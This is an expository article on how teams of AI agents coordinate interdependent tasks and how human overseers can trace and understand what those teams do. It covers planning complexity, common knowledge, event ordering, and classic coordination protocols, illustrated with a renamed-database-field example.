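# Coordinating Teams of AI Agents and Making Their Collective Behaviour Understandable to Overseers

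## Agent teams, their plans and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions over many steps. A team is several agents working toward a shared objective, whether or not one of them directs the others. Software developers use such teams to write and test programs, and researchers have tried them on financial analysis, web research and planning. The agents divide a goal into tasks. These tasks usually affect one another, so the agents have to coordinate. People remain responsible for the result, so they need to understand the team's behaviour well enough to step in when it goes wrong. Following each agent separately may not give them that understanding.

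### Agents and orchestrators

Chess engines and self-driving cars are agents in this broad sense, but most recent work concerns language-model agents, which choose their actions with a large language model and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the cycle that makes such a system an agent. The system plans a next step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A coding agent with a bug to fix might read a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change the line again. A single question and answer has no such cycle. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying that the system understands or intends anything as a person would.

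On the same account, two agents form a multi-agent system once one can affect the other's actions or the information it has, whether through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can read and write. The agents can all be instances of one specification, but each instance has its own context, the text its model works from, and what one instance reads does not reach the others unless something passes it on. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe this as an inherent drawback of teamwork, because a team has to compress into messages the continuous history that a single agent would keep, and some of it is lost.

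Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the goal, assigns tasks to the other agents and combines their results. In some designs, it can also overrule another agent's decision or decide when the team should stop. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools, where a main agent already started worker agents on parts of a job in parallel. Some developers now run far larger teams. Outside coding tools, agents serving different employees mostly came into contact by accident, in a shared document, calendar or codebase.

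### Four ways to arrange a team

Kim and colleagues sort teams by who can send information to whom. Suppose three agents have to research a company, one from its financial filings, one from the news and one from what its competitors publish. In an independent team, each agent works alone and sends its findings to a program that joins the three texts end to end. If the filings agent misreads the revenue figure, the wrong figure goes into the report because nothing compares the texts.

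In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the three subjects, reads the results and can send a doubtful figure back for checking. The workers don't message each other, so everything passes through the orchestrator, which can catch contradictions but can also become a bottleneck. In a decentralised team, which has no orchestrator, every agent can message every other, and the three hold rounds of discussion until they agree on a report. A hybrid team keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct channels between workers, so the filings agent can ask the news agent about a merger.

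The number of channels grows faster when all agents can message each other. Eight such agents form 28 pairs, whereas an orchestrator with eight workers has eight channels. Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing what agents do). In a centralised team, the orchestrator directs the work and messages carry findings back and forth. Agents in a decentralised team have to share findings and coordinate through the same discussion.

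Giving one agent a job title does not organise a team around it. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs, most of them by teams of coding agents. In some teams, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator, but it had no special channel, and the other agents' instructions did not mention the role. Messages did not begin to flow through that agent, and the teams did not reliably succeed more often.

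### What there is to coordinate

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Malone and Crowston drew on computer science, economics and the study of organisations, and wanted a definition that would fit both assembly lines and computer networks. For agent teams, a dependency is a relation between tasks that makes the right way or time to do one depend on another. If no task depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate, however many agents are at work. Malone and Crowston did not claim that their list of dependency types was complete, but three of the types account for much of the failure in agent teams.

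Tasks may need the same limited resource. In Malone and Crowston's example, three workers want one machine. They could take turns in order of arrival, keep to time slots fixed in advance, let a manager decide, or bid against each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) tests language-model agents on present-day equivalents: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking, and a queue of code changes that must get in before a release. Each agent serves a different user with different goals, which makes sharing harder than in a team with one objective. An agent's own time is also a limited resource, so assigning tasks is a special case of the same problem.

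One task may also need another's output. Malone and Crowston identify three requirements for this. The first task has to finish before the second begins, the output has to get from one to the other, and it has to be in a form the second task can use. A team can meet two of these requirements and fail the third, as when a file arrives on time in a format that the next program cannot read.

Some tasks must happen at the same time, such as everyone attending a meeting, while others must not overlap. For example, if two programs each add a deposit to the same bank account, and both read the old balance before either writes the new one, the later write erases the earlier deposit.

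### The renamed field

A small example shows all three dependencies. A company's customer database has a field named `phone`. Agent A must rename the field to `contact_number`. Agent B writes a program that reads the field and texts customers. Agent C writes the tests for B's program.

B starts by looking up the layout of the database and finds a field called `phone`. A few minutes later, A renames the field, exactly as requested. B's finished program is correct for the layout B saw, and C's tests check what they should, but the product breaks because the program uses a field name that no longer exists. If C tests against the real database, the test fails and B seems to be at fault. If C has built a small practice database with the old name, every test passes and the fault reaches customers.

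B's task depends on the new name, which A produces. All three agents work on one shared store of code and data. A's change and B's program must also go live at the same moment, or the product will read a field under the wrong name until both are live. A joint plan sets out the agents' tasks, who does each and in what order. In one possible plan, A goes first and announces the new name while B and C wait. In another, the team agrees the name at the outset and all three work in parallel, with B relying on A's commitment to use only `contact_number`. Synchronisation means adjusting the order, timing and content of tasks so that the dependencies are met, and formal models of joint planning define such conditions exactly. A communication channel alone does not give agents any of this. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point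 out that connecting agents and tools does not settle who is responsible for a subtask, which commitments the agents share, or how the plan should change when one of them cannot deliver.

Real teams fail in much the same way. Destefanis and Aste split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, one step each, and all ten runs failed over whether to round the numbers at every step or once at the end. The rounding rule affected two agents' tasks but was assigned to neither agent. The agents discussed rounding in every run and never agreed, so lack of communication does not explain the failures. All the runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might well settle the rounding question, but teams would still be vulnerable when a decision affects two agents' work and nobody is assigned to make it.

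### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person responsible for understanding a team's behaviour and able to intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly define human oversight as deliberate work that includes both monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. They add that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it.

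Several people usually share the job of overseeing an agent team. The main roles are operator, developer, user and auditor, and each needs different information. An operator watches the team while it works and needs to know its current state and likely next steps, for example that A has finished the renaming and B is about to submit a program. This information is much more useful before the release than after it. The developer who set up the team wants to know why B kept the old name and whether the same thing would happen again. A user who asked for the text-message program mostly wants to know whether it works and what to do if it doesn't, and gains little from forty pages of B's reasoning. An auditor arrives later and has to establish who caused what, and on whose authority.

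That last need, failure attribution, means identifying the agent and step that caused a team's failure. The renamed field shows why this can be difficult. C's test fails on B's program, but B used a name that was right when B looked it up, and A did as instructed. The best candidate may be whoever wrote the plan without specifying the order of the tasks. Reid and colleagues go further, arguing that some failures have no single origin because they arise from interactions between agents and appear in none of them alone.

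One person may fill several of these roles. A programmer who sets coding agents to work is often both operator and user, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how such developers review agents' work and what they find hard to see in it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising even one agent means keeping an accurate mental picture of a large and mixed stream of information, and that governance frameworks give little guidance on whether overseers can realistically do so at each decision. A team adds more such streams, along with the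 messages agents send each other.

### Records, explanations and transparency

Team transparency is how well an overseer can tell what the team is doing, why, and what it will do next, so it depends on the overseer as well as the team. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that takes this into account. The standard grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups, including end users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, because a person who lives with a robot needs different information from the engineer who repairs it. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to causes and meaningful to its recipient, whereas team transparency is measured by what the overseer can tell after receiving the information.

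Builders of agent teams use the word "transparency" more loosely. The early adopters interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) variously used it to mean audit logs, diagrams of agents' exchanges, help with debugging, regulatory compliance and openly available code. Two things that people call transparency need separate names, because a team can have either without being transparent.

Traceability means that a run leaves a record, called a trace, of its sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes traceability, which makes those items available for inspection, from provenance, which also models the relations among them, such as which search result an agent relied on for which claim. An explanation is an account that a person can use. For the renamed field, the trace might run to thousands of accurate lines,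 with B's look-up at 10:02 and A's change at 10:06 far apart in two agents' logs. The explanation takes one sentence: B's program requests `phone`, which A renamed four minutes after B looked it up.

An overseer can't learn what the team will do next from an explanation of one failure, even a good one. Some explanations are also poor. Mirsky and colleagues note that a language model's fluent account of its own reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer, yet still make people more willing to accept that answer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) reports similar warnings that showing people an agent's reasoning can create an illusion of explanation.

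### Two questions and the evidence on them

When do agents coordinate their tasks successfully, and why do they sometimes fail? Can overseers understand what a team is doing as a whole, even when they can follow each of its members? Good coordination and understandable behaviour don't always go together, because a team might coordinate flawlessly through exchanges that no person could follow, or fail in ways that everyone can see.

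Each kind of evidence has limits. Formal theory can prove what a team needs to plan well, but only under assumptions that real agents may not meet. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations with equal tools, instructions and computing budgets, so that they could trace differences in performance to the arrangement of agents or the model. However, they used benchmark tasks, which have clearer goals and scores than most work. Recorded runs show what agents actually exchanged, but a single run can mislead. When Destefanis and Aste collected data from the same configurations twice with the same model, the two collections gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows with team size on one of their two tasks.

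None of this settles whether people understand a team. Experiments with human overseers measure that directly, but under simplified conditions. Developers' reports and interviews come from real use, but they depend on what people noticed and were willing to tell. There is also one large case, the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where investigators had to work out afterwards what a great many agents had done. A single incident can prove that a problem occurs but can't show how often.

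## What theory says about planning together

Agents that share an objective can still be hard to coordinate because each acts on different information. Planning researchers have worked out how much computation it takes to find the best joint plan under those conditions. Computer scientists who study networks have proved related limits on what separate machines can know about each other and on whether anyone can later tell what order events happened in. Most of these results predate language-model agents, but they apply to any agents that meet their assumptions.

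### A model for agents with partial views

Suppose two agents look after a website that is either healthy or faulty. At each step, each agent gets a reading of "normal" or "fault" from its own half of the logs, then either waits or restarts the site. The readings are sometimes wrong. One restart usually clears a fault, but two at once take the site down. The agents have no time to message each other between steps.

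Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, describe problems of this kind with a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its elements are:

- a set of states the world can be in (here, healthy and faulty), one of which is the starting state
- a set of actions for each agent (wait and restart)
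- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every combination of current state and both agents' actions
- a set of observations for each agent (the two readings)
- observation probabilities, which give the chance of each pair of readings after the agents act and the state changes
- a reward, one number for the whole team, which depends on the state and on both actions
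- a horizon, the number of steps over which the team adds up its reward.

A local policy specifies one agent's action for every sequence of readings that the agent might have had so far. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one for each agent, and the planner must find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. The planner can do this centrally and in advance, knowing all the probabilities. Only the execution is decentralised, meaning that once the run begins, each agent acts on its own readings and no controller sees everything.

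A single controller that saw the true state at every step would have a much simpler problem, an ordinary Markov decision process. It would need only a rule for choosing actions from the current state and time. A controller that received both agents' readings and chose both actions would face a problem of intermediate difficulty, because it would have all the available evidence but still be unsure whether the site was faulty.

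### Why the search grows so fast

At the first step, an agent on the website team has seen nothing. At the second, it has seen one of two readings, and at the third, one of four sequences of two readings. Its policy therefore has to specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations. With two actions to choose from in each, the agent has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the pair has 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint policies. Each further step roughly squares the number of joint policies.

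| Steps | Situations per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 billion billion |

These counts don't fully explain the difficulty, because a single controller with both sets of readings has even more policies to choose from, about 4.4 trillion over three steps. But the controller can work backwards from the last step and choose the best pair of actions separately for each possible history of actions and readings. Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 16 (four pairs of actions times four pairs of readings), so there are only 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 histories, each with four pairs of actions to choose from.

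Two separate agents can't divide the problem in this way. After two "fault" readings, agent A should restart the site only if agent B will wait. B's action depends on readings that A hasn't seen and on B's policy for each of them. Changing one line of A's policy can therefore change the best choice on every line of B's.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can remove this difficulty in general. For a controller that sees the state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. For a controller with uncertain readings, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time. For two or more agents with separate readings, it is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve every case,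 and exact methods will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. This result covers runs with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. If the run has no fixed end, no algorithm can solve every case.

The proof uses the puzzle of covering a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the planning version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent one of them. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for instance if the squares are adjacent and the tiles don't match. Since neither agent knows which square the other has, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both policies contain the same complete solution to the puzzle. A single controller that saw both squares would only have to find two tiles that fit. The environment reveals the squares' positions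 one binary digit at a time, so 80 steps are enough for a grid about a million squares wide.

With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even if their combined readings always reveal the exact state. The team then has all the information it needs, but that information is split among the agents.

The theorem rules out a fast method, with or without a language model, that finds the best joint plan for every team. This is a worst-case result. The tiling agents have to agree on about a trillion answers without communicating, and few working teams face anything like that. The theorem does not show how often hard cases occur in practice, or how good a plan a fast method finds for ordinary ones.

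### Loosely coupled teams

Joint planning ought to be easier when the agents' tasks seldom affect one another. Brafman and Domshlak turned this intuition into a mathematical bound in *From One to Many* (2008). They call an agent's action internal if it involves only facts that no other agent uses or changes, and public otherwise. In a delivery fleet, driving is internal to each truck, while loading a package is public if another vehicle could pick it up at the same place. A planetary rover's plan consists mostly of internal actions, such as driving, warming up devices and calibrating instruments, but taking a measurement is public if another rover could also take it.

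Their algorithm first looks for a workable schedule in which each agent takes at most one public action. In a workable schedule, some agent supplies whatever each public action requires, and no agent undoes it before it is needed. Each agent must also be able to fill the gaps with its own internal actions. If there is no such schedule, the algorithm allows two public actions per agent, then three, and so on.

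The time this search takes grows exponentially with δ, the number of public actions that the busiest agent needs, and with ω, the tree-width of the network that links agents whose actions affect each other. Tree-width measures how tangled a network is. It is 1 for a chain or tree of any size, but it rises with the size of the team if every agent affects every other. The total time is roughly f(I) · exp(δ) + exp(δω), where I is the time needed to plan for one agent alone and f accounts for the extra work of planning around fixed public actions. If δ and ω stay the same, adding agents or lengthening their plans increases the time only polynomially. The saving depends on each agent having a fairly small problem of its own, and dividing the work gains little if one agent's problem is about as large as the whole team's.

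The form of the agents' commitments can also greatly affect how hard planning is. Suppose an agent needs a file that any of twenty others could write. If the plan specifies only that someone will write it, the planner has to consider all twenty together, and the tree-width can grow with their number. Brafman and Domshlak found that the network can become much simpler if each commitment specifies the supplier and the time, which reduces the tree-width to 1 in this example.

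The three agents in the renamed-field example are loosely coupled in this sense. Agent A can spend an hour checking the database, and agent B can rewrite the texting program ten times, without either affecting the other. Only the field's name and the moment of release connect them. But Brafman and Domshlak's planner starts with a full list of what every action requires and changes, so it can identify which actions are public. Software teams rarely have such a list, so a loosely coupled team can still fail because nobody noticed one of the few links. In the example, B's look-up of the field name seemed to concern only B until A's change made it matter.

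Brafman and Domshlak also assume complete information and actions whose outcomes are certain, so their bound does not apply to teams whose members have only partial views, such as the website agents. There is some evidence that loose coupling helps those teams too. Shekhar's (2021) planners for a simplified version of the decentralised model solved much larger problems than the leading Dec-POMDP methods of the time, and the test problems often involved loosely coupled agents.

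Dependencies make a team harder to plan for, and they also limit how much time it can save. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, to teams of language-model agents. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can finish at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. Five agents can work up to 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.7 times as fast when half of it is. In the second case, even an unlimited number of agents could at most double the speed. These limits don't account for the time agents spend coordinating.

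### What a team can know

To carry out a joint plan, agents often need to know what the others know. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines several degrees of group knowledge. The weakest is distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone with all its members' information could work it out. In the renamed-field example, A knows that the field has a new name, and B knows that the program requests the old one. Together these facts imply that the program will fail, but neither agent knows it will. An overseer could predict the failure by comparing the two agents' traces.

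A stronger condition is that everyone in the group knows the fact. A still stronger one is that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The fact is common knowledge if all these conditions hold.

These levels can determine what agents are able to do, as Halpern and Moses show with an old puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes. So she must be muddy, and Bob reaches the same conclusion about himself.

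Without the announcement, Alice could not have reasoned this way, because she would have had no grounds to think Bob knew anyone was muddy. It would not have helped if their father had told each of them privately. The same difference can matter when an orchestrator chooses between messaging each worker separately and posting in a channel that all the workers know the others read.

### The coordinated attack

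A few levels of knowledge are enough in the puzzle, but some joint actions need all of them. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals camped on opposite hills. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will be defeated. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured on the way.

General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A can't safely attack yet, because A doesn't know the message arrived and B wouldn't attack without it. B therefore sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives, so A now knows that B knows the plan. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and realises that A won't attack without it. A then has to confirm the confirmation, and doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge but leaves the latest sender unsure.

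No other way of exchanging messages solves the problem. Suppose that some protocol guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that they stay put if no message gets through. Take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. The general who sent the last of these messages doesn't know whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. The other general would then have to attack as well, without having received it. One message fewer would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. So under any protocol that keeps the guarantee, the generals never attack, even when every message gets through.

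Halpern and Moses prove that generals with a correct protocol must have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack, and that messages over an unreliable channel cannot create this common knowledge. Messages that are sure to arrive but may take any length of time cannot create it either.

Even a small, known uncertainty about delivery time is enough to prevent common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and doesn't show when it was sent. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it, then another second to be sure that the receiver knows this, and so on for ever. A shared clock solves this version of the problem. If the message states when it was sent, its sending becomes common knowledge one second later.

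Agents A and B would be in the generals' position if each had to make its own change and the new field name and the new program had to go live at the same instant. A team can usually avoid the need for simultaneous changes, for example by keeping both field names in the database until the program has switched.

### What real systems settle for

Computer networks coordinate all the time, so most of them must do it without common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe several weaker kinds of agreement that computers can reach by exchanging messages.

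| Kind of agreement | What it provides | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | If one agent acts, the other very likely acts too | Messages that usually get through |
| Within a time window | All agents learn the fact within, say, two seconds of one another | A broadcast that reaches everyone at nearly the same time |
| Eventual | Every agent learns the fact at some point | A channel that may be slow but never loses a message |
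| By each agent's own clock | Every agent knows the fact when its clock shows a set time | Known limits on message delays and on how far the clocks differ |

The generals could settle for probable agreement. Suppose each messenger has a 1% chance of capture, independently of the others. General A sends three messengers and attacks in any case, and General B attacks if at least one arrives. A then attacks alone about once in a million times. That risk would be acceptable for most software, but Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol over an unreliable channel can remove it. No protocol over such a channel can even guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

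Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge, which is safe as long as they never come across anything that contradicts that assumption. Halpern and Moses compare this with a database kept at several sites, which may record a transaction at slightly different times. Until every site has recorded it, their histories are inconsistent, and a program that relies on them can go wrong.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that part of the trouble comes from the usual definition of common knowledge, which requires all agents to gain it at the same instant. Slight differences in timing make that impossible. By that standard, people at the end of a video call have no common knowledge of anything new that anyone said during it. They propose to define common knowledge by events instead. When sending a message, the sender knows that the receiver, on receiving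 it, will know that the sender knew, and so on at every level. In their example, a messenger leaves one general at noon and is certain to reach the other within two hours, in time for both to prepare for an attack at sundown. The first general can safely begin preparing when the messenger leaves, and the second when he arrives. The new definition doesn't help the generals in the original problem, because their messenger might never arrive. But for many joint actions, guaranteed delivery in time is enough, even if nobody knows exactly when the message will arrive.

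Language-model agents may do worse than these results suggest. Halpern and Moses count an agent as knowing everything that follows logically from what it has received, even if it never works the consequences out. If such an agent can't guarantee a coordinated attack, no language model can. But a positive result for such an agent may not hold for a real one, which can overlook a message in its own context. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents write to each other in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and that their mistakes are harder to define than a computer crash. In Destefanis and Aste's experiment, the eight agents could not settle on a rounding rule even though their channel worked throughout.

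### Events with no recoverable order

Overseers who investigate a failure usually want to know what happened first. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) showed that it is sometimes impossible to tell which of two events came first when separate machines communicate by messages. He defined a relation, "happened before", that does not depend on physical clocks. One event happened before another if both occurred on the same machine in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. If no chain leads in either direction, the events are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

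In the example of the renamed field, the database counts as a machine too. It received B's look-up before A's command to rename the field, so the order of those two events is certain. But no chain connects the renaming with B's writing of the line of code that requests `phone`. B could have written that line a minute before the renaming or a minute after, and the messages would have been the same.

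Lamport's logical clocks are counters consistent with the "happened before" relation. Each machine adds one to its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message it sends. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past that number. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect, but an event with a lower number did not necessarily happen before one with a higher number. For example, if the counters for A, B and the database all start at zero, then the database renames the field at 4 and B writes the faulty line at 5, even though the two events are concurrent.

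Engineers can still use these numbers to put all events into a single list, breaking ties by a fixed rule. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that serve different people or organisations, attaches the numbers to important messages to give auditors one agreed order. Part of any such order is arbitrary, however, because other valid counters would arrange the concurrent events differently.

Vector clocks can show which events are concurrent. As *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains, each machine keeps a list of counters, one for every machine, and attaches it to each message it sends. A machine adds one to its own entry at each event. When a message arrives, the machine also raises its other entries to match any higher ones in the attached list. With the entries in the order A, B, database, the renaming gets (1, 1, 3) and B's faulty line gets (0, 3, 2). Each list is higher than the other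 in at least one place, so neither event happened before the other. This works only for recorded messages. If B had learned of the new name from a shared file that nobody logged, the clocks would wrongly show that B couldn't have known.

Physical clocks can settle some of the remaining cases if they are accurate enough. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running teams of agents, treats each recorded time as a range. The traces in the renamed-field example put B's look-up at 10:02 and A's change at 10:06. If each clock could be wrong by up to a minute, the ranges don't overlap, so B's look-up came first. If the error could be up to three minutes, the ranges overlap, and an overseer would need the record of messages to establish the order.

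Even a correct order of events can mislead someone who is judging an agent's decision. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a code-review team. A testing agent reports that a patch has passed its tests, then runs a further check, finds a fault and sends a second message. Before that message arrives, another agent, the Committer, decides to merge the patch. The Committer has followed its rule, which is to merge a patch that has passed if it can see no later failure, but it has still merged a faulty patch. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so an auditor could easily conclude that the Committer ignored a failed test. Bollig's method uses vector clocks to track which events each agent could have known about when it made a decision.

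## How agents synchronise plans: the main methods

No fast method finds the best joint plan for every team, so designers use methods that usually produce a workable one. These methods differ mainly in what the agents exchange, which might be bids for tasks, promises with deadlines, news about a shared goal, or only edits to a shared file. That choice also affects what an overseer can read afterwards.

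The renamed field is a good test case for each method. As before, agent A changes `phone` to `contact_number` in the database, agent B writes the texting program, and agent C tests it.

### Announcing tasks and bidding for them

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way to assign tasks in a network where machines lack information about which others are free. A machine with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions bidders must meet, the information they should supply, and a deadline for bids. Idle machines that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager awards the contract to a bidder, which becomes the contractor and sends reports as it works or when it finishes. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts,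 so the same machine can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

Managers and contractors may use different criteria to choose a match. In Smith's example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic. The managers look for sensors of several types spread across their area, while each sensor gives priority to the nearest manager because communication will be easier. The bidding takes both criteria into account, and the agents don't have to send either to a central scheduler.

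Smith kept the number of messages low by making bids binding and not notifying unsuccessful bidders. If nobody bids, the manager can request an immediate reply, and the other machines answer that they are busy, are ineligible or have ranked other tasks higher. The manager can then wait or relax the eligibility conditions, depending on the answers. A manager that detects a contractor's failure can announce the task again.

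Suppose an orchestrator announces three tasks for the texting product. Only A has permission to change the database, so A wins the renaming, and B and C win the program and the tests. Every task has gone to a suitable agent, but the product still breaks because the announcements don't link A's task to B's. The orchestrator could include the new name in B's announcement or delay that announcement until A has reported, but only if it already knew about the dependency. Smith considered the protocol best suited to problems that divide into fairly independent subtasks with little need for synchronisation.

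The messages make a good record of responsibility because they show who offered each task, who bid, who won and what the winner reported. But Smith's design has no central register of contracts, so an overseer has to collect the records from the individual managers. If B had subcontracted the tests to C, the orchestrator might have no record of C's involvement.

### Exchanging parts of plans

Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser developed partial global planning for sensor networks, where agents told each other their schedules and adjusted their own. Decker and Lesser generalised it to other kinds of work in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (1995). Their agents exchange commitments to particular tasks instead of complete schedules, and each agent keeps its own scheduler.

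The agents describe their work in a language called TÆMS. A description is a tree, with an overall task and its deadline at the top and the actions that agents can schedule at the bottom. Each action has an expected duration and an expected quality, a number for how good the result will be. A rule at each branch calculates a task's quality from the qualities of its parts. Under the rule "min", a task is only as good as its worst part, so the team needs to complete every part. Under "max", a task is as good as its best part, so completing one is enough.

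Arrows across the tree show how tasks affect each other. If one task *enables* another, the second is worth nothing until the first is done. If one task *facilitates* another, doing the first beforehand makes the second quicker or better. In one of Decker and Lesser's examples, a facilitating task halves the time another agent needs and raises the quality of its result by 50%. A task can also *hinder* another, making it slower or worse.

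In the database example, A's renaming enables B's look-up of the field, and B's program enables C's final test run. The agents would coordinate as follows:

1. Each agent starts with its own part of the tree. It searches for links between its tasks and other agents' tasks, and they exchange descriptions of the tasks involved.
2. A finds that its renaming enables B's look-up. A's scheduler calculates that A can finish by 10:06, and A enters this as a commitment in its own schedule.
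3. A sends the commitment to B. Messages take a minute to arrive, so the deadline that B receives is 10:07.
4. B's scheduler moves the look-up from 10:02 to 10:07. B writes the wording of the text messages in the meantime.

Agents can also avoid duplicating work. If B and C both plan to build a practice database, each commits to doing so and tells the other. Both then use the same rule to decide which action to keep, such as the one with the lowest identification number. If the first messages arrived, they don't need another round.

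An agent may break a commitment if another schedule would be worth more. Suppose A values the renaming at 20 and receives an urgent repair job that it values at 30. Based on these values alone, A would postpone the renaming. But if B has reported that finishing the renaming on time is worth 100 to the team, A keeps the commitment. If A does postpone, it sends B a new deadline and B reorders its work again. One change could in principle set off a long chain of others, but Decker and Lesser found that this generally doesn't happen, partly because agents break the less important commitments first and often have several ways to do a task.

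Decker and Lesser's method is weakest at finding the links, which requires code written for each type of work. With sensors this can be simple, because two agents that monitor overlapping areas probably have related tasks. In the database example, the code would have to detect that B's look-up depends on a change A hasn't made yet. If it missed that, A would have no reason to make a commitment to B.

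When the links are there, an overseer has a record of which tasks depend on which, who promised what to whom, and when a promise changed. But a commitment specifies only a result and a deadline, not how the agent will produce the result. Each agent also stores only part of the tree, so the overseer has to combine several partial versions.

### Committing to a shared goal

Agents can keep every promise about their tasks without having agreed on what to do if the whole undertaking fails. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts drivers in a convoy, who are doing something together, with drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate only by following signs and rules.

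Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, worked out the obligations between drivers in a convoy, where one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. Suppose each intends to play their part for as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realises that they don't know the way after all, they can no longer carry out their intention, and are free to speed off without telling the follower. Misunderstandings can break up the convoy too. If the follower stops because of engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

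A better definition has to rule this out. Two agents have a joint persistent goal if:

- they mutually believe that they haven't achieved the goal yet
- they mutually believe that both of them want to achieve it
- each of them keeps it as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that they never can, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

Mutual belief resembles common knowledge, except that the belief may be false. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately found that the goal is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this a mutual belief.

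An agent therefore can't silently drop out. When it discovers that the goal is impossible, it stops pursuing it but must tell its teammates, and this duty lasts until they all know. It also can't give up merely because it suspects that a teammate has. Levesque and colleagues first tried a simpler definition that treated the team as one agent with one set of beliefs. It failed because one team member may know that the goal is impossible while another doesn't.

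Suppose A discovers that the billing system also reads `phone`, so the renaming can't go ahead. If the three agents have only their own separate intentions, A can turn to other work without telling B, while B finishes a program that requests a field that will never exist. A joint goal obliges A to tell the others, but it doesn't prevent the original failure. When A renamed the field successfully, the shared goal of a working product was neither achieved nor impossible, so A wasn't obliged to report the change.

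The theory also assumes that teammates can always establish the right mutual belief, but messages over an unreliable channel can't guarantee this, as in the coordinated attack problem. Levesque and colleagues suggest an expiry date as one solution.

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, do more to address the original failure. In their SharedPlans model, collaborators agree on a recipe for the task, even if parts of it are still missing. Each intends that the group succeed and that the others succeed at their parts, and each part has its own individual or shared plan. In their example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she should not plan to use a pan when he needs it. Similarly, if A intends that B's program work, A has a reason to tell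 B the new field name, provided A can work out that B needs it.

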